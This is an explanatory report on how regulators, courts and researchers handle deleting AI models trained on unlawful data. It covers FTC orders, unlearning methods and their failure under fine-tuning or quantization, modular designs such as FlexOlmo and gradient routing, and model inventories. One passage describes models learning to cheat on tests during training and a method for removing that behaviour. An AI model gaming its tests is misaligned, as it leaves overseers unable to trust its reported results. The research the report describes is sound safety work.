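| What the company must delete, besides the original data | Models and algorithms | Models and algorithms | Data, models and algorithms |
| Required link to the original data | "Developed in whole or in part using" it | The same | "Derived in whole or in part" from it |
| Deadline for deleting models | 90 days | 90 days | 45 days |
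| Outside recipients | No duty to notify them | No such duty in Davis Wright Tremaine's list | The company must identify them and tell them to delete |
| Proof of deletion | Sworn statement | Sworn statement | Sworn statement, plus any replies from recipients |

Only the Rite Aid order set out a procedure for copies outside the company. Within 60 days, Rite Aid had to identify the third parties that had received the material from it, send them the complaint and the order, and instruct them to delete the photos and anything derived from them. It also had to demand written confirmation and forward the replies to the FTC.

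This procedure has gaps. It exempts government bodies and covers only parties that received material from Rite Aid itself, so Rite Aid did not have to trace its recipients' customers. An outside company that ignored the letter would not necessarily violate the order, which binds Rite Aid, its staff and agents, and people who knowingly act with them. The order also describes recipients ambiguously, as parties that received photos and videos "and" any derived models, so a lawyer could argue that it does not cover a company that received only a model.

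### Checking that a company has deleted a model

All three orders rely on a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The Everalbum order also lets the FTC check that statement by demanding further sworn reports and records within ten days, interviewing willing employees, and posing as a customer. The order lasts at least 20 years, and a violation can lead to civil penalties. However, the order does not require an independent engineer to search the company's servers or test its later models.

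Deleting a model also makes it harder to test later whether another model was built from it. Suppose Everalbum had renamed a copy of its model, fine-tuned it and sold it as a new product. An investigator could buy and examine the product, but the ancestry tests used in disputes such as the one over Pangu compare a suspect model with its possible parent. If the company had deleted the official copy of the parent, the investigator would have nothing to compare the product with. A hash recorded before deletion would identify an exact copy but not a fine-tuned one.

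A regulator could avoid this problem by keeping a sealed copy of the model for comparison. The Everalbum order leaves room for this because it lets the company keep otherwise forbidden material if a government agency asks it to. The company must then describe what it has kept and why.

### The FTC's change of direction

The commission used the remedy more often after Everalbum. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that privacy settlements commonly required the deletion of data and algorithms under Lina Khan, who chaired the commission from 2021 to 2025. It also reports that on 30 March 2026 Mark Meador, a current commissioner, called such deletions "the more extreme measures" but said all options remained open.

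On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over allegations that OkCupid had broken its privacy promises by giving users' photos and other personal data to an unrelated company. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids the two companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, but does not require anyone to delete data or models. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) calls the settlement the commission's first privacy action of this kind under its new chair, Andrew Ferguson, and notes that the order also omits the compliance programme that many earlier orders imposed.

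The recipient deleted the data anyway. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) identifies the recipient as Clarifai, which had obtained the data in 2014 to train facial-recognition models. In April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, which included three million photos. It then told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models built from the data and had not shared the data with anyone else. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing.

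Twelve years passed between the transfer and the deletion. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use. Its assurance about third parties covered only the data, so customers may have received copies of the models, and other developers may have built on them.

The FTC may also change its older orders. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructs it to review its final orders and to seek to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, written by one of Rite Aid's lawyers in the 2023 case. *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC* (Ensor and Feldman, 2026) reports that the commission has set aside at least one order, a 2024 order against the company Rytr, in December 2025. The reversal shows that a deletion order's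 long term does not guarantee that it will stay in force, though it does not show that the FTC will reopen its deletion orders, because the Rytr order concerned a tool for writing customer reviews.

### Cases that leave the model in place

A court or settlement may treat the files and the model separately. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. The settlement therefore required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not to delete any model. Deleting the files is as simple as deleting an agent skill, but it doesn't remove anything a model learned from the books.

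When a developer trains a model on personal data unlawfully, European privacy regulators may fine the developer, restrict the use of the data, or order the developer to erase the part it used unlawfully. If that is not possible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the measure is proportionate. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out these powers in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024.

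The Board also considered companies that deploy a model somebody else trained. Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on a base model whose developer unlawfully copied posts from a patients' forum. If the model still contains personal data, the bank must make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer trained it lawfully. As part of that assessment, it must consider where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. The developer's violation does not automatically mean that the bank has broken the law.

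If the model is anonymous, however, the developer's earlier violation should not affect the bank's use of it. Data protection law would still apply to any personal data the bank collects while running the chatbot. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from its weights, or of obtaining it by asking the model questions, is insignificant, considering all the means somebody is reasonably likely to use. The Rite Aid order made the original company responsible for finding the recipients, while the Board expects a deployer to check the developer's conduct. Both approaches depend on lineage records, which are often missing.

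### Two courts on whether weights contain a copy

Copyright law raises a similar question about what a model contains. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich answered it differently within a week of each other.

In the London case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim, which was about training, because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a model file, could be an infringing copy, but ruled that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights had never contained or stored Getty's images. Getty won only a limited part of the case, about trade marks that appeared in generated watermarks.

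The Munich case concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, showed that OpenAI's models reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the weights therefore contained reproductions of them, even though the words were stored only as numbers. It also ruled that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this memorisation, and granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages.

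The two courts applied different laws to different evidence, so their rulings do not directly contradict each other. A model can memorise some works and not others. An engineer might extract a famous song from a language model but fail to extract any of a million photographs from an image generator.

The difference matters for derivative models. On the Munich court's reasoning, anyone who copies weights that contain memorised lyrics also copies the lyrics, including a developer who downloads an open model to fine-tune it. On the London court's reasoning, a model made by copying works is not necessarily a copy of them, and people who distribute such a model are not dealing in infringing copies. The Munich judgment was still open to appeal when the court issued it, and in December 2025 the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the question of infringing copies.

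### Exact and approximate unlearning

A company that faces a deletion order might ask to remove only the unlawful data's effects and keep the rest of the model. Researchers call this kind of removal *machine unlearning*. Let D be all the training data, S the part to remove, and A the training procedure. *Exact unlearning* produces a model with the same probability distribution as A(D without S), the result of training without S. The definition refers to a distribution because repeated training runs give different weights.

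For a simple model, exact unlearning takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose a model predicts the price of any house as the average of four known prices (100, 200, 300 and 400), which is 250. To remove the last price, an engineer calculates (4 × 250 − 400) / 3 = 200, the same prediction that training on the first three would have given. A large language model has no such formula, because each training step depends on all the earlier ones. The sure way to unlearn data exactly is to retrain the model without it, unless the developer planned for removal by keeping the relevant parts separate.

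*Approximate unlearning* aims only to come close. In the formal version, the probability that the unlearned model has any given property must satisfy

P(unlearned) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained) + δ

and the same must hold with the two models exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, an outcome with a 10% probability after retraining can have a probability of at most about 11.1% after unlearning. Researchers can prove such limits for some simple models. Developers of language models usually change the weights and then test the model's behaviour, which gives no such guarantee.

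One common method continues training but rewards the model for predicting the unwanted text badly. Another, RMU, disrupts the intermediate values a model computes when it reads about the unwanted subject. Both can lower a model's score on a test of that subject to about the level of guessing. But a low score does not show whether the model has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it.

### Whether removed knowledge comes back

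*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test of whether unlearning removes information or only suppresses it. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts, then fine-tuned the model on some of those facts and asked about the others. The facts were independent, so learning the first group could not teach the model the second. If the model could again answer questions about the second group, the information must still have been in its weights. For facts the models had learned in their original training, this brief retraining recovered 88% of their accuracy before unlearning. At that rate, a model that had first answered 60% of the questions correctly would return to about 53%.

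In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models from which the unlearning method RMU had supposedly removed dangerous knowledge. Ten examples unrelated to that knowledge were enough to recover most of it. A developer could therefore restore the knowledge by accident while adapting the model to another task.

Compression can have the same effect. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. At full precision, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. Rounding their weights to four bits raised that to 83%. These methods change each weight only slightly, so rounding can give many weights the same values they would have had without unlearning. Copies compressed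 this way are common on public repositories.

Leaving the data out from the start works much better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods. The filtered models are close to what a company would get by retraining without the unlawful data, though the study tested resistance to relearning a subject rather than the removal of particular people's records.

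Another method combines unlearning with distillation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first suppressed an unwanted ability, then trained a partly randomised copy of the model on the suppressed model's outputs. They report that the copy resisted relearning the ability as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. That is still a large amount of training, and a regulator would have to decide whether resistance to relearning satisfies an order to delete.

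### Why unlearning in a parent leaves its children unchanged

Even perfect unlearning in a base model does not change derivatives that already exist. In the earlier example, a fine-tune added (0.3, −0.1) to a model with two weights, θ0 = (0.5, 0.2), giving (0.8, 0.1). If the base model's developer then removes a fact by changing the first weight from 0.5 to 0.4, the fine-tune's weights remain (0.8, 0.1) because they are stored in a separate file.

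The fine-tuned model's owner could apply the same correction and get (0.7, 0.1). But fine-tuning changed the weights after the model had learned the fact, so the correction might no longer remove the fact and could also damage what the model learned during fine-tuning. An adapter distributed as a separate file is easier to deal with, because its owner can attach it to the corrected base model. The adapter was trained for the old weights, though, so the owner would need to test the combination and might have to retrain the adapter.

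### One order and six models

Suppose a company trains a base model partly on private messages that it collected unlawfully from users of its app. It fine-tunes the base model into Support, which answers customers' questions. A hospital obtains both models under a contract, fine-tunes the base model into Clinic, and then merges Clinic with Support to make Desk. A start-up rents access to Desk and trains a small student model, Mini, on Desk's answers, starting from separate random weights. The company has also made the base model public. A hobbyist downloads it, fine-tunes it to write poems, and publishes the result, Poet, without naming the base model.

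A regulator then orders the company to delete the models. Neither the Everalbum order nor the Rite Aid order defines "developed" or "derived" for a model made from another model, so the table gives a plausible reading of each wording.

| Model | Holder | "Developed using" the messages (Everalbum, WW/Kurbo) | "Derived from" the messages (Rite Aid) | Could the company find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
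| Base model | Company | Covered | Covered | Yes, if it has a full list of copies |
| Support | Company | Probably covered | Covered | Yes, from its training records |
| Clinic | Hospital | Probably covered, but no duty to notify the hospital | Covered, and the company must notify the hospital | Yes, by asking the hospital |
| Desk | Hospital | The same as Clinic | The same as Clinic | Only if the hospital discloses it |
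| Poet | Hobbyist | Probably covered, but no duty to notify the hobbyist | Covered, and the company must try to identify the hobbyist | Perhaps, by testing public models |
| Mini | Start-up | Doubtful | Arguable, but no duty to notify the start-up | Probably not |

If the company fine-tuned Support only on lawful data, it could dispute the first wording by arguing that it did not develop Support "using" the messages. The words "in part" make this argument weak, because Support's weights started as those of a model trained on the messages. "Derived" describes the relationship better. Rite Aid's wording covers derived data as well as models, and that data might include Desk's answers.

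Finding even the company's own copies may take time, as it did when OpenAI shut down its research model's family. To find Poet, the company could compare hidden units in the base model with those in public models, as in the test by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues. That test would detect the relationship without a parent tag, but the company would have to choose which of millions of models to examine and run the test before deleting the base model.

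The same test would show no relationship between Mini and the base model, because they started from separate random weights. The start-up never received anything from the company, so even the Rite Aid procedure would not cover it. The hospital's customer records might show that the start-up had requested an unusual number of answers, but the order does not require the hospital to check them. Mini may have learned little from the messages, or it may reproduce some of them, and nobody could tell which without testing it.

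If the company had used the unlawful messages only to fine-tune Support, the base model, Clinic and Poet would be unaffected, and the company could delete Support without retraining the base model. The hospital could stop using Desk and return to Clinic if it had kept a copy. Mini would still contain whatever it had learned from Support through Desk. The start-up could remove that only by training a new student on Clinic's answers.

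## FlexOlmo and other designs with removable parts

Retraining a whole model to remove one data source is expensive, so some researchers plan for removal before training starts. They direct the influence of each source into its own group of weights, which an operator can later delete.

### Why ordinary experts are hard to separate

A mixture of experts, the design Huawei used for Pangu Pro MoE, seems to have such groups already. In each layer, a small component called the *router* scores every expert for the current token and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The model runs only the experts with the largest shares, multiplies each one's output by its share, and adds the results. For example, if four experts have shares of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, the model might run only the first two. If their outputs are 10 and 20, the result is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 11. Developers use this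 design mainly to save computation, since most experts don't run for any given token.

Normally a developer trains the router and all the experts together on all the data, without assigning medical text to one expert and legal text to another. The training also penalises the model for using some experts much more than others, which can spread the tokens of a single document across many experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) point out in *EMO* that experts trained this way often specialise in low-level patterns, such as prepositions and punctuation. A medical question contains both, so answering it requires experts that have little to do with medicine. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the experts the model used most for a subject, accuracy on that subject fell by about 10 percentage points, and when they kept only an eighth, it fell by about 15.

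EMO is a mixture-of-experts model that selects a pool of experts for each document, such as 32 out of 128. Every token in the document must use experts from that pool. Documents on similar subjects come to share experts, although nobody labels the subjects. Keeping a quarter of EMO's experts lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 3. The full model scored slightly lower than an ordinary mixture of experts on four of five groups of tests and slightly higher on the fifth.

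These results show that a few experts are enough to handle a subject, but not that deleting them would remove it, because other experts may cover it too. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested deletion on Command A+, a Cohere model with 218 billion weights. They chose six groups of experts that each seemed to serve a particular ability or language, and recorded their predictions before switching any group off. A group counted as separable if switching it off damaged its own ability at least three times as much as any other. The researchers also compared each group with random groups of the same size. Separable groups were rare, and whether a group counted as separable often depended on how the researchers measured the damage. The same method found separable groups in a smaller Qwen model, so it is able to detect them.

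### How FlexOlmo keeps data owners apart

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a mixture of experts in which each expert learns from one owner's data. An owner can train an expert without showing the data to anyone else, and can withdraw the expert later. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, led the work.

Suppose a newspaper publisher wants to contribute its archive. The institute first trains a public model with seven billion weights on public web text. The publisher downloads this model and copies the part of each layer that a mixture of experts duplicates. It trains the copy on its articles and freezes the rest of the model, including the original part, which serves as the public expert. The new expert therefore learns to work alongside the public one. Since all the owners use the same public expert in training, their experts also work together fairly well without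 being trained together.

The router has one row of numbers for each expert. The publisher creates its initial row by averaging numerical representations of 1,000 of its documents, then adjusts the row while training the expert. The institute then combines all the experts into one model and stacks their rows in the router. It also slightly lowers the score of every owner's expert, because each row was trained against only the public expert and not the other owners' experts. If the publisher withdraws, the operator can delete its expert and row without retraining the model.

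The researchers first tested a version with public text and three other datasets: mathematics, code and educational text.

| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo without coordinated training | 38.8 |
| Best earlier method of combining separate models | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same computation but half the data | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same data but twice the computation | 51.5 |

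The last row gives an estimate of how much performance owners lose by keeping their data apart. FlexOlmo scores 3.7 points less than a model trained on the pooled data, though part of that gap comes from the extra computation. Running FlexOlmo also takes more computation than running an ordinary model. A later version with three active experts used about 2.5 times as much computation per answer as a comparable model without experts.

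The full version has 37 billion weights and includes experts from seven data owners. It raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4, a relative gain of about 24%. The paper's headline gain of 41% is larger than the gain calculated from either set of averages. The institute simulated the owners by assembling all seven datasets itself.

### Withdrawing an expert

When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news articles and stayed about as good at unrelated tasks. But the public model, which doesn't have that expert, scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the full FlexOlmo. Removing the expert removes the influence of the owner's articles but leaves most of the ability to write news, because the model also learned it from other data.

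The basic form of FlexOlmo passes the test for purging a component. Adding the publisher's expert changes none of the existing weights, so deleting that expert leaves exactly the model the institute would have built without the publisher. An auditor could confirm this by comparing hashes of the remaining parts.

An optional step weakens this guarantee. After combining the experts, the institute can adjust all the router's rows together on public documents that resemble each owner's data. This raised the full version's average score from 51.3 to 52.4. But if an owner later withdraws, the remaining rows still reflect that owner's expert and the documents chosen to resemble its data. To restore exact removal, the operator would have to return to the original rows or repeat the adjustment without that owner.

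The public model is a larger exception. If it contains unlawful data, withdrawing an owner's expert does not remove that data. The institute would have to retrain the public model, and the owners would then have to retrain their experts to fit it. The institute tried to keep news out of the public data with an automatic classifier, so any articles the classifier missed would also remain after the publisher withdrew.

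### Extracting the owners' data

An owner who shares an expert keeps the documents private but hands over weights trained on them. To measure how much text can be extracted from those weights, Shi and colleagues took a 32-token passage from each of 10,000 mathematics documents and had the model continue it ten times. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original.

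The public model produced a match for 0.1% of the documents although it had never trained on the mathematics data, because some passages have predictable continuations. A separate model trained on the mathematics data produced matches for 1.6%, and FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert did so for 0.7%. The test can detect heavy memorisation, because it extracted 60% of documents from a model that the researchers had trained 100 times on a small dataset.

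The researchers think the mathematics data probably gives an upper limit, because it was the smallest of the owners' datasets and the expert trained on it three times. But their figures list 20.3 billion tokens of mathematics and only 9.9 billion of Reddit posts. Training an expert on 50 billion tokens would repeat the Reddit posts about five times, so the expert might memorise more of them.

A hospital might consider even a 0.7% extraction rate unacceptable, since it would mean that 700 of 100,000 patient records could be extracted. For private or sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend *differential privacy*, a training method that limits how much any one example can influence the weights, but they did not test it in FlexOlmo.

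### Experts for later stages of training

Developers train FlexOlmo's experts on large amounts of text. A commercial chatbot also needs *post-training*, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extends FlexOlmo's approach to post-training with a system called BAR.

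Freezing everything except the expert no longer worked. A tool-use expert trained this way scored only 20.3 on tool use, about the same as a model with no such training, because it could not learn the special tokens that mark a request to a tool. Allowing the token-handling layers to change raised its score to 46.4. For reinforcement learning, the researchers had to let all the shared layers change. Each expert then had its own version of those layers, and the researchers averaged these versions when they combined the experts.

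The combined model, with experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, scored 49.1 on average, compared with 50.5 for a single model retrained from an earlier stage on all the data. Replacing an old code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9, and none of the other six scores changed by more than 2 points. But adding the experts lowered the conversation score from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7 in BAR.

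Averaging the shared layers makes an expert easy to replace but hard to remove completely. For example, if training the mathematics expert leaves one shared weight at 1.2 and training the code expert leaves it at 1.4, the combined model uses 1.3. Deleting the code expert leaves the weight at 1.3, although it would have been 1.2 without that expert. To remove the code expert's influence, the operator would have to keep each expert's original version and recalculate the average, as with a merged model. The operator would also have to retrain the router without the code expert.

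### Splitting the data into shards

With FlexOlmo, an owner can withdraw a whole dataset without retraining, but removing a single document means retraining that owner's expert. *Machine Unlearning* (2019), by Bourtoule and colleagues, covers requests to delete individual records. Its method, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), splits the training data into equal parts called shards and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no information during training, and their predictions are combined, for example by voting.

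To delete one record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Dividing each shard into slices shortens this retraining. The developer adds the slices to the training one at a time and saves the model before adding each one. If a shard has ten slices and the record is in the eighth, the developer returns to the copy saved before slice eight and repeats only the last three stages.

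With 20 equal shards and no slices, deleting one record means retraining one model, or about 5% of the original work. The saving shrinks quickly when several people ask at once. For any one shard, the chance that a random deletion misses it is 0.95, and the chance that 20 independent deletions all miss it is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The expected number of shards to retrain is

20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰) ≈ 12.8

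so 20 deletions require about 64% of the original work. This assumes, as Bourtoule and colleagues do, that training time grows in proportion to the amount of data. If all 20 records came from one owner and the developer had put that owner's data in a single shard, only one model would need retraining.

*An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) classes SISA as exact unlearning, but describes the result as a group of "weak learners" because each model sees only a small part of the data. According to *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024), SISA stays accurate on simple tasks, but complex tasks require additional methods such as transfer learning, which starts every shard's model from a base model. Deleting a record from a shard would not remove anything the base model had learned from another copy of that record. A developer who applied SISA to a large language model with 20 shards would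 also have to run 20 models for every answer.

### Sending training data to chosen weights

Gradient routing is a training method meant to give a single model removable parts. At each training step, an algorithm calculates the *gradient*, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's error. The developer can cancel some of these changes depending on the example's subject. Suppose a model has one weight, u, for general text and another, v, for biology. An article about cells would normally raise u by 0.2 and v by 0.1. The developer cancels the change to u, so the article changes only v. After training, the developer removes the biology part by setting v to zero.

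Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In one experiment, they directed 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small group of hidden units in a model with 700 million weights. They then removed those units and briefly retrained the model on virology text. The model's *loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was still 0.182 higher than before on text about biological threats, but only 0.032 higher on general web text. So the method had also affected related words that were not on the list.

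*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, introduces a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The researchers switch off the weights reserved for biology while the model trains on text known to be about other subjects. The rest of the model learns to work without those weights, so removing them later does less damage.

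They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the articles labelled as biology (a weak filter) and another that also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment (a strict filter). The table shows how much training computation each method in effect wasted, compared with an ordinary model trained on everything. A figure of 99% means that the ordinary model would reach the same loss with only 1% of its training.

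| Subject of the test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The researchers wanted a high figure for biology, which they were trying to remove, and low figures for the other subjects. Masking removed slightly more biology than the strict filter and kept more of the neighbouring subjects. It made the model about 5% worse on general knowledge, whereas the filtered models improved there because the training time saved by filtering was used for other articles.

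The removed knowledge was also slow to relearn. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it matched the ordinary model on biology. The masked model and the strictly filtered one both needed 92 million tokens of biology. A model treated with RMU, the method for unlearning after ordinary training, needed only 13 million. Masking therefore increases the data needed for relearning, but doesn't prevent it. It also can't stop a user from pasting the missing information into a prompt.

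Earlier evidence was less favourable. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), Ghosal and colleagues used gradient masking to confine repeated passages to particular hidden units. The masked model performed worse than an ordinary one even before they removed those units, and removing them did more damage the longer the model had trained. The two studies used different masks and tried to remove different things. Shilov and colleagues also found that results depended heavily on the version of gradient routing, and that the original wasted far more computation than theirs.

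### Mislabelled data

A developer who filters data or masks gradients has to label the data first, and a classifier will miss some examples. Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of these mistakes by trying to remove Spanish from a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. If they had filtered the data instead and missed the same text, they would have trained the model on all of it.

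The researchers found that training on unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the weights already reserved for Spanish. Those weights had learned Spanish from the labelled examples, so training on more Spanish adjusted them further. The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This trend is encouraging, but the largest of these models is thousands of times smaller than a leading commercial one.

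### Separate modules for different customers

A provider may want to keep a dangerous ability for some customers rather than delete it for everyone. For example, a vaccine laboratory might need detailed knowledge of viruses that a general chatbot should not have. The method in Shilov and colleagues' main experiments is poorly suited to this because the model was bad at biology even with the reserved weights in place. Effectively, 85% of its biology training was wasted. Loosening the masks reduced this to 30% but made removal less thorough.

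*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a system that adds small modules to every layer of a model, one for each restricted subject. The provider can switch these modules on or off for each customer. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. One training run produced results close to those of five separate models trained on filtered data, with about a fifth of the computation.

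Adapters trained on top of a base model that had never seen the four subjects worked about as well as GRAM when only one adapter was active. Using several adapters together lowered performance, whereas GRAM's modules could be combined without loss. GRAM also removed subjects more fully when some labels were missing. With only half the data labelled, it was as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training, while the filtered models and the adapters were as good as one after 85%. Even 60% leaves a good deal of ability, partly because general knowledge of language helps a model predict text on any subject.

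GRAM's shared layers also learn from the restricted data. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues let about half of the batches of restricted text change the shared weights as well as the module, because strict separation made the modules less capable. Switching off the virology module therefore limits what the model can do but doesn't remove everything it learned from the virology articles. This might be enough for a provider controlling access to dangerous knowledge, but not for a company ordered to delete everything it derived from particular records.

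The results held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although the largest sizes had only one training run each. The relearning test used about half a million tokens, so it represents an attacker with little data. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether post-training would preserve the separation. Morrison and colleagues had to let reinforcement learning change the shared layers in BAR, which gives some reason to doubt that it would.

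*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the idea to behaviour such as cheating on tests, which OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded. The researchers add two small branches to each layer of Qwen3-32B, one for behaviour to keep and one for behaviour to remove. They fine-tune the model on equal numbers of ordinary attempts at tasks and attempts that exploit the scoring, then disable the second branch before deployment. This can remove only what the branch learns during fine-tuning, so anything Qwen3-32B had learned about cheating in its earlier training stays in its original weights.

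### Use by leading developers

None of these papers reports that a leading developer uses gradient routing, SISA or withdrawable experts in a commercial model. Shilov and colleagues say leading developers increasingly filter their training data, citing OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Filtering fits into existing training methods, but a developer who later wants to remove another subject has to retrain the model.

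Anthropic has supported research on both selective gradient masking and GRAM, which shows that it is interested in these methods but not that it has adopted them. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that GRAM would add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. Before an expensive training run, a developer would also have to decide which subjects or sources to separate, possibly years before a court or regulator objects to one of them.

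## Component inventories, audits and legal duties

FlexOlmo's operator can delete a publisher's expert because it knows which expert the publisher trained. Developers who don't build models from removable parts can still list their systems' components in a bill of materials. The two main formats are *CycloneDX*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, and *SPDX*, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as formats for ordinary software. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added fields for AI models and datasets, and CycloneDX lets an author attach a model card to a component.

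Governments have started to recommend what component inventories should contain. Cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries outlined the idea in June 2025 in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence*, hosted by the German agency BSI (2025). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of minimum elements in seven groups: the inventory itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. Whoever compiles an inventory should record when one component largely derives from another, and a model's description should name any model from which its developer fine-tuned or distilled it. In principle, this answers Cesarano and Monperrus's complaint that inventories describe single artefacts without their lineage.

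The guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some duties under EU law. The working group considered listing an AI system's degree of autonomy but left it out. It warns that an inventory does little for security unless a company connects it to tools that look for known vulnerabilities. In July 2026 the US agency CISA and its partners updated the equivalent list for all software. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian partner, notes that AI systems may need additional elements.

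### An inventory for one chatbot

The bank in the earlier example built a chatbot from a public base model and an adapter. Suppose it now adds two tools, one that looks up account balances on the bank's own server and one that converts currencies through an outside company's website. A short inventory might contain the following entries, with hashes shortened to four characters.

| Field | Base model | Adapter | Balance tool | Currency tool |
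|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Machine-learning model | Machine-learning model | Application | Outside service |
| Supplier | Model developer | Bank | Bank | Currency company |
| Version | 3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | Unknown |
| Hash | 9f2c | 51ab | c07e | Unknown |
| Licence | Developer's own | Internal | Internal | Service contract |
| Training data | "Public web text" | 12,000 letters to customers | None | Unknown |
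| Depends on | Nothing listed | Base model 3.1, hash 9f2c | A networking package, version 4.2 | Unknown |

CycloneDX lists the first three entries as components and the currency tool as a service. SPDX records the links between entries as typed relationships, such as "trained on" or "descendant of".

The adapter's last field would let an installer check automatically that the adapter and base model match. Aharon and colleagues had to check this themselves when they found an adapter made for Llama 3 among those listed for Llama 3.1. The currency column is mostly empty because the bank can't inspect a program on another company's server, and that company can change the program without the inventory changing. If the bank rented its base model over the internet, the base model's column would have the same gaps. A careful author would also list the chatbot's system prompt.

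### What hashes and signatures prove

A hash can confirm that a file is the one listed in the inventory, and a signature shows that nobody has altered the inventory since its author signed it. Neither shows that the inventory's statements are true.

| Claim | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| The server holds the adapter in the inventory | Matching hashes prove it at the time of the check |
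| The bank issued this inventory | A valid signature proves it, if the auditor knows which key is the bank's |
| The bank trained the adapter on the 12,000 letters | A hash of the letters identifies them but doesn't connect them to the adapter |
| The base model learned only from public web text | Hashes and signatures provide no evidence |
| The chatbot never reveals another customer's balance | Hashes and signatures provide no evidence, so the auditor has to test it |

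Some research tools try to provide the missing evidence linking a model to its training data. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) describes AIBoMGen, which writes and signs an inventory during training and includes hashes of the datasets. AICert uses security hardware to tie the dataset hashes and training settings to the finished model. If the hardware is trustworthy, an auditor can confirm that a particular training run read certain files and produced a certain model. The auditor still has to examine the files to learn what they contain and test the model to learn what it does. The developer has to collect this evidence during training, so these tools could not settle a dispute like the one over Pangu if they were applied only afterwards.

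### How complete are real inventories?

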